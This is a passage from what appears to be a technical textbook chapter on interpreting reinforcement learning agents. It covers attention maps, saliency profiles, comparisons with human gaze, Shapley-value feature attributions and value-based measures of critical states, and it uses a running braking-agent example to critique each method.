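The agent played well despite the bottleneck. Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 games and scaled the scores so that 0% means random play and 100% a human player's score. The attention agent's median was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a deeper network without attention and 45.0% for that deeper network with a memory added. But the attention agent did badly in some games. In Tennis it scored 0.7%, while the deeper network without a memory reached 307.4%.

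To test whether the queries need to come from memory, they trained two alternatives on seven games. One used the same learned queries at every step, and the other had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
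| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |
| Median | 541.1% | 274.8% | 274.5% |

Mott and colleagues describe significant drops in six of the seven games, but in Enduro all three agents scored nearly the same. Both of the lower medians are the Enduro scores. In Seaquest the agent with fixed queries scored highest by far, although the full agent had reached 546.5% there in the main benchmark. Results for a single game therefore seem to vary a lot between training runs. Queries from memory have a large advantage in the other five games, which suggests that they usually help.

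### Fish, corridors and trip-wires

The attention maps mostly highlighted what a human viewer would expect, such as the player, the enemies and the score. To test whether the agent reacted to these objects or had memorized the game's routine, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the picture in Seaquest, a submarine game. The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. It existed only in the picture, so the agent's shots could not destroy it. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish was still there, the agent turned back and fired again.

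The action network receives all visual information through the attention weights, so the fish can only have affected the action through them. This makes the test more informative than a correlation between attention and behaviour. But it is one example with one kind of object, and it provides little evidence about the more elaborate strategies that Mott and colleagues inferred from other maps.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the attention maps showed bright paths running from the player along the corridors of the maze. Mott and colleagues interpret these paths as a scan of possible future routes, and saw the agent switch to another path when a ghost was ahead. They also used Greydanus and colleagues' blur method to make separate saliency maps for the policy and the value estimate. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the policy depended mainly on the area right around Pac-Man, while the attention further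 along the corridors matched the parts of the screen that affected the value estimate. The forward scan may therefore have had more to do with predicting the return than with choosing the next move.

They also describe "trip-wires". In Space Invaders, two spots of high attention moved with the ship, one on either side, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the agent dodged the other way. In Breakout, attention spread out around the ball and then narrowed to a line, and when the ball crossed that line, the agent moved towards it. Such spots are often empty, so a blur map would miss them, but an attention map can show that the agent keeps reading them. The trip-wires are still an interpretation of videos. A simple test would have been to set the attention weight at one of these spots to zero as a bullet approached.

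Mott and colleagues tested whether the dim parts of the attention maps matter. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's peak to zero, rescaled the rest, and had the agent play 15 games with the original maps and 15 with the altered ones. With the altered maps, its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. A viewer can therefore mostly ignore the dim areas, but the test doesn't establish that every bright area matters.

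### What an attention map leaves out

The map shows the weights $A$ but not the values $V$, and the answer depends on both. A bright cell on a ghost could mean that the agent read the ghost's position, its direction or its colour. The map also doesn't show what happens to the answer afterwards, and the action network might not use the answer at all.

Each cell of the attention map can also contain information from outside the pixels it is drawn over, because the vision network mixes information across the screen before the attention layer. The sizes of the agent's layers imply that each cell draws on a patch about 36 pixels wide in the current frame. The vision network's memory can then pass information to the next cell, 8 pixels away, at every step, so after about 20 steps a cell at the right edge could hold information from the left edge. The map doesn't show how much of this happens.

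The braking policy shows what could go wrong. Give it two cells, one for the road and one for the warning light, with scores of 2.2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the vision network has mixed its inputs so that both cells have the value $L$. The answer is then

$$a = 0.9L + 0.1L = L$$

With a brake logit of $4a - 2$, this is the same policy as before, which depends only on the light. But the attention map puts 90% of the weight on the road, so someone looking at it would conclude that the agent brakes for obstacles.

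### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued about this problem in most detail. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on networks that read texts, for example to judge whether a film review was positive.

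For the first condition, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average for negative film reviews was 0.37. These networks read the whole text before the attention layer, so each word's representation could contain information about all the others. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average rose to 0.65. In a task of classifying posts as being about hockey or baseball, the same change raised the average from 0.08 to 0.65 for one of the two classes. This fits the suspicion that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement between the rankings.

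To test the second condition, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. Very different weights often gave nearly the same output in other texts too. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, because a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

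Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. The alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, and no trained network had produced them. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a news task this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. A task that doesn't need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.
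- They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For the negative diabetes cases they varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives found by search less impressive.
- They transferred the learned weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
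- They trained a whole network to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked on all four remaining datasets, with no real loss of accuracy. But when they gave weights from such a network to the simple one, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

The learned weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter. But the fourth test confirms that a network can make the same predictions with quite different weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation. It may still be plausible, meaning that it gives people a sensible reason whether or not that reason matches the computation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the fourth test to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce such different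 weights, so the result depends on the task.

An unchanged output in the shuffling test can mean that the weights are meaningless, or just that two places happened to contain the same information. In the mixed version of the braking agent above, swapping the two weights changes nothing, and the map is misleading. Now suppose that the cells are not mixed and hold $O$ and $L$, so the answer is $0.9O + 0.1L$. Because $O$ and $L$ are always equal in training, swapping the weights still changes nothing in any training situation, but this time the map is right. With both present, the agent brakes with probability 0.881. Removing the obstacle lowers that to 0.168, while switching off the light lowers it only to 0.832.

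Jain and Wallace's point about mixing also applies to Mott and colleagues' agent, whose vision network combines neighbouring cells and earlier frames. But "the same output" needs a more careful definition for agents. A change of 0.01 in the probability of a label is negligible, but the same change in an agent's action probabilities could lead to about 10 different actions over 1,000 steps, and each can take the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached. Whole-game scores, as in Mott and colleagues' test of the dim areas, are a better measure.

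Work on driving and robots suggests that the worry is justified. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) grouped a steering network's attention into blobs and checked whether each one affected the output. In two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no effect. *STAR* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the attention map misses a real change. Its method alters a robot policy's internal state while the policy runs, but the attention maps for the same input looked much the same with and without the alteration, and the share of attention on the object to be handled barely changed.

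A more direct approach is to block attention and measure how performance changes. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, did this with two robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. On a set of object-handling tasks, the policy π0.5 normally succeeded 99.5% of the time. It always failed when they blocked its attention to the image during action generation, but still succeeded 98.0% of the time when they blocked its attention to the text. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 74.0% to 32.5% without attention to the image and to zero without attention to the text. These policies learn mostly from demonstrations rather than reward, and blocking attention puts them in a condition they never encountered in training. Even so, the success rates show which input each policy needs to attend to for these tasks, which attention weights alone cannot establish.

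### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues, whose test with recoloured bricks came up earlier, measure saliency repeatedly during training to find when an agent started to rely on the wrong input. They call it "attention", but their agents have no attention layer, and they compute the saliency with relevance propagation.

Their profile adds up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to an object $o$:

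$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k^{\text{out}}(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

$X$ is a set of 50 labelled inputs, and $S$ contains the neurons of the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90% of the output's relevance. $R_k^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron, and $P_o$ is the set of the object's pixels. The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile comes from changes in the network's weights. In the actor–critic agents, the actor and the critic share this hidden layer, so the profile does not cleanly separate choosing an action from predicting the return.

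The profiles are easiest to read as shares, but an input's share can fall even as the policy comes to depend on it more. With weights of 4 on the light and 0 on the obstacle, the light has all the relevance when both are present. If more training raised the weights to 6 and 2, the light's share would drop to 75%, but switching off the light would change the brake logit by 6 instead of 4.

The first case study compares four learning algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, all four shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before their scores had noticeably improved. The two algorithms of the Deep Q-Network family later shifted relevance back to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which these algorithms learn repeatedly, caused this. When they retrained the agents with buffers of 100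 to one million steps, the bricks' share of relevance was about 25% with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. Basic Deep Q-Network agents with smaller buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for the other algorithm, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

The final profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. Separation between the groups ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), with ten agents per algorithm.

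**Rewards.** The second case study uses three versions of Pong: one with the usual single ball, one with a second ball that earns nothing, and one where hitting the second ball also earns reward. The second ball ended up with more relevance than the first when it earned reward. When it earned nothing, agents relied mainly on the first ball but kept some relevance on the second. The profiles of these two groups were almost completely separate (0.97 on the same scale, with 50 agents in each group).

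Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share, though those trained with the worthless ball still sometimes hit it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the preferences.

They regard the interest in the worthless ball as an unintended strategy, but the rules of their game suggest another reason for at least some of it. Both balls start in the middle and move in the same horizontal direction but in opposite vertical directions, so at first each ball's position reveals the other's. Like the warning light, the worthless ball earns nothing but helps predict something that does. This would explain the ball's relevance better than it explains why the agents hit it.

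In the third case study, a simulated arm with 26 muscles receives images and proprioception, the information about its own joints and muscles. In one task, it uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Relevance was mainly on proprioception while the arm was learning to reach the joystick, and shifted to vision as reward came to depend on parking the car.

In the other task, the arm presses whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a screen. Proprioception kept the larger share of relevance, plausibly because the buttons never moved and the agent could learn their positions by feel. When Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres, these agents put significantly more relevance on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones ($p = 0.009$, ten agents in each group).

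They conclude that the original agents may have overfitted to proprioception. This is plausible, but the new agents had hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 against the original agents' 76.4. The study therefore compares agents that can press buttons with agents that mostly can't. Moving the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones would have tested the claim more directly. The difference was in the same direction when gradients replaced relevance propagation, but it was not conclusive.

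Beylier and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Someone has to define the objects in advance, and a profile of objects can miss relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. An object's size also affects its share of attention. When they doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was higher even before any training, so that increase could not have come from learning.

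### Comparing saliency with human gaze

A profile shows what an agent relies on but not what it should rely on. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the eye movements of expert players as a standard. They trained a network on recorded gaze to predict where an expert would look in any frame, including frames only the agent had reached. They represented the agents' attention with the blur-based saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. Like Beylier and colleagues, they call these maps the agent's attention, although no attention layer is involved.

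They compared the two maps by their correlation and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this form penalizes an agent only for neglecting places where people look:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x Q_x \log \frac{Q_x}{P_x}$$

$P_x$ is the agent's saliency at pixel $x$, and $Q_x$ is the predicted human gaze there. Guo and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Where $Q_x$ is close to zero, the formula barely penalizes extra saliency, which is sensible because people can keep track of objects without looking at them.

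Across six games, the correlation between the maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Even the gaze network had a correlation of only 0.562 with real gaze, so the final figure is less low than it looks. During training, similarity to human gaze rose and fell with the game score, and the average correlation between them was 0.813. Any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, but the score's correlation was only 0.404 with similarity to a map of movement on the screen, and −0.258 with similarity to a map of eye-catching colours and edges. Similarity to gaze is therefore more than a by-product of time spent training, though this doesn't show that looking where people look causes good play.

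The discount factor also changed the maps. Agents' attention was most similar to people's at $\gamma = 0.9$. In Breakout, saliency at that setting was mainly on the ball, while at $\gamma = 0.9999$ it was on the number of lives left, which matters only much later. The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ scored 15% more than the one with the usual 0.99 in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man.

Guo and colleagues' most practical idea is to sort an agent's mistakes into bad perception and bad policy. They collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. Bad perception appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent's maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in normal play. In one example, the agent neglected an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, but the agent still ran into clearly salient ghosts, which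 is bad policy. The agent in *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how players sample the screen, similarly picked out its own character as relevant but still played poorly.

Gaze is an imperfect standard because it misses what people remember or see from the corner of their eye. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to include this information by training a network to find the smallest parts of the screen from which it could predict a player's next action, for both humans and agents. On a scale where 1 is chance, the resulting maps for human players scored 3.26 for agreement with gaze, and those for agents 2.49. People's actions were also predictable from fewer parts of the screen than agents' actions. These maps show what a network needs to imitate a player, which may differ from what the player used. Still, new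 agents that saw only the parts of the screen marked by the human maps learned slightly better on average than agents that saw everything, while agents restricted to the areas where people were predicted to look did badly in all six games.

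## Dividing credit among state features with Shapley values

Changing one input at a time fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the action, as with the braking agent that stops for the light or the obstacle. Shapley values deal with this by measuring what an input adds to every combination of the others, including those without its substitute. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

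### Averaging over every order

A game has a set of players $F$ and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(C)$ for every group $C$ of players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The Shapley value of player $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the players can join one at a time. The term in square brackets is the change in payoff when $i$ joins a group $C$ that is already there. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in $C$ come before $i$.

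Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. In each of the six orders in which the parties can join a coalition, the second to join completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of those orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

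Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The credits add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$ (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount as each other get the same credit (symmetry), and players who never add anything get none (nullity). If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Nullity doesn't follow from the other three conditions, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies those three but gives credit to a player who contributes nothing.

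### Hiding a feature from a policy

For an agent, the players are the features of the state, such as the light and the obstacle, and the payoff can be the probability of an action. The formula requires that probability for every subset of features, but a network trained on two inputs cannot run with only one of them.

One could train a new policy for each subset, but these would be different agents, whose behaviour need not resemble the original's. One could also replace each hidden feature with a placeholder such as −1, but the network never learned that −1 means "unknown". Beechey and colleagues instead leave the policy alone and average its output over possible values of the hidden features:

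$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\; \pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the values of the known features, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the fraction of the times the agent observes those values in which it is in state $s'$. Of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the average of the original policy weighted by these fractions is provably the closest to the original in mean squared error.

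This is the conditional convention. The marginal convention, also called interventional, draws the hidden values from the agent's states without regard to the known ones:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\; \pi(a \mid s_C, s'_{\bar{C}})$$

where $s'_{\bar{C}}$ are the values that $s'$ supplies for the hidden features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two conventions agree only if the features are independent. In the braking agent's training, the light and the obstacle are always equal, so the conventions disagree as much as they can. With an obstacle ahead, the light on and a policy that responds only to the light, the results are:

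| Known features | Probability of braking, conditional | Probability of braking, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle only | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Light only | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| **Credit to the obstacle** | **0.19** | **0** |
| **Credit to the light** | **0.19** | **0.381** |

When neither feature is known, the agent brakes half the time, which leaves a rise of 0.381 in the probability of braking to divide between them. Under the conditional convention, an obstacle implies that the light is on, so knowing about the obstacle is equivalent to seeing the light. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.381 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.19. Under the marginal convention, the hidden light is on in half of the draws whether or not there is an obstacle, so knowing about the obstacle never changes the probability of braking.

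For the agent that brakes if either feature is present, both conventions give each feature 0.19. Shapley values thus correct the failure of changing one feature at a time, which gave each feature a score of 0.

### Which answer is right about the obstacle

The conditional credits measure how much each feature reveals about what the agent will do. Someone who learns only that there is an obstacle can infer that the light is on and predict braking with probability 0.881. The marginal credits measure how the network's output changes when someone replaces a feature's value and keeps the others fixed.

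The conditional convention uses the policy's output only in states that the agent visits. The policies with brake logits $4L-2$, $4O-2$ and $2O+2L-2$ act identically in those states, so both features receive a credit of 0.19 under every policy, and these credits cannot be used to tell which policy the agent has learned. Marginal credits distinguish the three policies, because the obstacle gets 0 under the first, 0.381 under the second and 0.19 under the third.

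The same problem occurs in Beechey and colleagues' example of a car that follows arrows on road signs. On its route, a right arrow always appears with a distance of 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles. For turning right at the first junction, the arrow and the distance each get a conditional credit of 0.25, although the car is described as ignoring the distance when steering.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither convention is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. This credit is misleading about the model's formula, but it could help reveal whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature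 that its designers excluded.

They then tried both conventions on tasks with a measurable goal. For loan applicants, they ranked the features by their credits and set them to their averages one by one. Following the marginal ranking lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on its prediction. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking found more of the right genes when the model was sparse, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

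"Why did this agent brake?" is more like the loan question, since it concerns a particular model. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the conditional convention altogether, arguing that it infers causation from correlation. Beechey and colleagues still prefer it for agents. They argue that trained networks use nearly every input to some degree, so the marginal convention's guarantee of zero credit for unused features matters little. They also object that the marginal convention can produce states that do not exist, where a change in the policy's output has no clear meaning.

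That objection is stronger in some environments than in others. A tic-tac-toe board with nine crosses will never occur, so a network's response to it matters little. But a warning light can come on by mistake when the road is clear, and the braking agent's response matters a great deal even though training never included that case. The marginal answer is therefore more useful for this agent.

Readers of a published Shapley explanation need to know which convention it follows. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal convention. People may also find unrealistic combinations easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every hidden feature separately, which produces even more unrealistic combinations.

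### Separate credits for behaviour, outcome and prediction

The function $\tilde{\pi}_s^a$ explains behaviour. For outcomes, Beechey and colleagues define $\tilde{v}_s^\pi(C)$ as the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts on only the features in $C$ whenever it is in $s$, and sees everything elsewhere. For predictions, they average the value estimate instead of the action probability:

$$\hat{v}_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\; \hat{V}(s')$$

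The difference is that $\tilde{v}$ lets the agent act worse for lack of information, while $\hat{v}$ only makes the forecast less informed. With an obstacle ahead and the light on, the conditional credits for the braking agent are:

| Payoff to divide | Nothing known | Both known | Credit to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of braking | 0.5 | 0.881 | +0.19 |
| Outcome: expected return | −5 | −1.19 | +1.90 |
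| Prediction: an accurate value estimate | −0.60 | −1.19 | −0.30 |

Seeing the light makes the agent more likely to brake, which improves its return. But the light also signals an obstacle, so it lowers the predicted return. The outcome credit concerns the agent's information about the obstacle, which stays on the road throughout. On a clear road, the light's outcome credit is 0 because the reward is the same either way.

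Earlier studies had often applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value estimates. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek's main argument in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) is that this explains a predictor rather than the agent's performance. A value estimate assumes that the agent will see every feature when it acts, so averaging that estimate doesn't show what the agent would do, or how much reward it would receive, with a feature missing.

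Their first example is a small gridworld where the best action is always to go north. The agent pays 1 per step and receives 10 at the goal, so the return is 8 from the two squares in the first row and 9 from the two in the second. From the first row, the credit for the $y$ coordinate works out as follows:

- If neither coordinate is known, the predicted return is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, which is 8.5. Learning $y$ lowers it to 8, a change of −0.5.
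- If $x$ is already known, the prediction is the average of 8 and 9, which is again 8.5. Learning $y$ again changes it by −0.5.

The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore −0.5. But an agent that always goes north earns 8 from this square whether or not it observes its position, so the outcome credit is 0.

The opposite error occurs in the tic-tac-toe game between perfect players, where every square gets zero prediction credit but the opponent's two marks in a line get the highest outcome credit.

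These examples are deliberately extreme, since one has a constant policy and the other a constant value. The two kinds of credit also differed persistently in a random gridworld with 80 states. Still, the 2023 paper goes too far in concluding that Shapley values of a value function are unrelated to behaviour. A Deep Q-Network chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so a feature that changes the gap between two estimates can change the action.

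Behaviour credits can also be a poor guide to performance. In one state of another gridworld, the $x$ coordinate gets more credit than $y$ for the best action, but both contribute equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely, which the behaviour credit for the best action doesn't measure. A feature can even have negative outcome credit. In a taxi game, knowing the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowers the expected return, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location tends to drive to the destination first.

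### What an average leaves out

Incorrect Shapley values can still seem to make sense, as happened with the same taxi game. The 2023 paper gave a plausible reason why the taxi's $y$ coordinate mattered more than its $x$ coordinate: knowing $y$ prevents penalized pick-ups in the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues later found that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' credits. The explanation had seemed convincing because it was true of some combinations of features, but a Shapley value averages over all of them.

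The average also hides how features work together. Suppose one agent brakes if either the light or the obstacle is present, another brakes only if both are, and a third has the brake logit $2O+2L-2$. With both present, each feature's credit is 0.19 for all three agents under either convention, but the agents would behave very differently if the light failed.

Averaging a feature's credits over all the states the agent visits does not measure the feature's importance. Beechey and colleagues prove that conditional behaviour credits always average to zero over these states. The light, for example, gets +0.19 for braking when it is on and −0.19 when it is off. Averaging the absolute values of the credits avoids this cancellation. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do this in *ReShap* for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One of their agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, and its features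 correctly received almost no credit, since credits divide up the agent's departure from its average behaviour.

### Reducing the cost

An exact explanation requires the payoff for every subset of features, and each payoff is an average over states. With $n$ features and $|S|$ states, the number of steps grows as $2^n \times |S|$. The braking agent has only four subsets. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board has 16 features, and so 65,536 subsets. It also has about 175,000 states, so one explanation could take over 11 billion steps. For images, researchers usually reduce the number of features. Qian and colleagues compress four frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers and divide the credit among those, but someone has to work out what each number represents.

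Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two extra networks instead, in a method called FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, the first network is trained to predict the original policy's action probability from a state with some features masked. Many states look the same once masked, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the policy's action probabilities across those states, which is exactly the conditional payoff $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$.

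The second network outputs a credit $\hat{\phi}^i$ for every feature at once. Training makes the credits of each sampled subset add up to what that subset achieves:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) - \tilde{\pi}_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\phi}^i(s,a;\theta)\Big|^2$$

The expectation is over visited states, actions and subsets, with the subsets weighted to match the Shapley formula. A final correction spreads any error in the total equally over the features. For the braking agent, the obstacle alone and the light alone each raise the probability by 0.381, so the second network would learn 0.381 for each. These add up to twice the correct total, so the correction subtracts 0.19 from each, leaving the exact Shapley values. After training, one pass through the second network gives the values for any state.

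Beechey and Şimşek checked the method against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the outcome credits. An error just under that limit would mean that estimates were typically off by about 0.1, which is large compared with a credit of 0.19. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second.

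The amount of training needed rose with the number of states but hardly with the number of features. In versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least 280 billion states, the first network needed about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to learn behaviour, and the second needed about 0.7 to 0.8 million. Accuracy at this scale is unknown, because nobody can compute the exact credits for games this large and a low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first.

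A variant drops the first network and instead uses the policy's output in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small game, the variant halved total training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. But it needs matching states, which are hard to obtain when states are continuous and the agent rarely sees the same value twice.

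### Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

People often want to know why an agent took one action rather than another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, proposed counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose, and Shi and Liu (2025) published a later version as *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*. The payoff to divide is the difference in value between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

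$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a)$$

$Q^C$ comes from an agent trained on only the features in $C$. A second version averages the difference over all alternatives, and a third compares the values of the states that the actions lead to.

Shi and colleagues tested the third version in a three-by-three gridworld where moving right is always best. From the top-left corner, moving right leads to a square worth 11.0, with 3.2 credited to the row and 7.8 to the column. Moving up leaves the agent in the corner, worth 9.0, with 3.2 credited to the row and 5.8 to the column. The difference is 0 for the row and 2.0 for the column, which is consistent with moving right changing only the column. Because Shapley values are linear, this is just one set of credits subtracted from the other. Subtracting is still useful because it removes the row's 3.2, which is unrelated to the choice.

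But an agent that always moves right doesn't need to know its row or column. The 2.0 reflects the difference in value between the two destinations, so Beechey and colleagues' objection to explaining a predictor applies here too. This method also trains a separate agent for every subset of features, so the credits describe a family of agents, and each added feature doubles the number of training runs.

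Their taxi results are harder to interpret. In one state the passenger has reached the destination, and the best action is to drop them off. The four features' credits for this action, compared with the average alternative, add up to about −1.5. The total could not be negative if the credits divided the action's advantage in return. It may be negative because comparing the values of the next states leaves out the reward for the drop-off.

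The braking agent shows how much this kind of explanation can differ from an explanation of behaviour. With an obstacle ahead, braking is worth 10 more than going, and on a clear road the two are worth the same. The difference averages 5 over training. Under the marginal convention, Shapley values computed from the true action values credit the obstacle with the whole rise from 5 to 10 and the light with none of it. This explains why braking is the better action, even though the policy brakes because of the light.

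## Reading the agent's value estimates

The Shapley values for the braking agent showed that what makes an action valuable can differ from what makes the agent choose it. Researchers still study value estimates closely because they forecast outcomes, which action probabilities don't do. For example, an estimate of −10 for going predicts the return if the agent doesn't brake, while a high brake logit only makes braking likely.

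### Finding the moments that matter

On an empty motorway it hardly matters whether a car drifts slightly left or right, but if the car in front brakes hard, the next action matters a great deal. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call such moments critical states and give two ways to find them. One looks for states where the policy's entropy is below a threshold $t$:

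$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) < t$$

Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The other way uses the action values, and measures how much worse a random action would be than the best one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

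Ordinary training can make a policy almost deterministic, with low entropy in every state. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that an agent gives up randomness only where it would reduce its reward. They still found the action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator cuts off extreme steering commands, the policy can vary its commands without changing what the car does.

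The two measures give different results for the braking agent. Its entropy is 0.365 whether the light is on or off (a coin toss would have 0.693), because the agent chooses its preferred action with the same probability in both situations. By this measure, a clear road is as critical as an obstacle. The true action values differ by 10 in front of the obstacle and are equal on the clear road, so the second formula gives 5 for the obstacle and 0 for the clear road.

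Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used a similar measure to cut long recordings down to short summaries. They define a state's importance as the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Their program watched an agent play 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps around the most important states. A new clip replaced the least important one if its state scored higher. Because the top clips can all show similar events, a second version compared each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and could replace only that one.

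The choice of formula can change which moments count as important. Suppose two actions are safe and worth 10 each, while a third is fatal and worth −10. The best action is worth 20 more than the worst and 6.7 more than the average. *HIGHLIGHTS* would probably include this moment. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 0 here. That seems right if the agent would never consider the fatal action, but not if it might.

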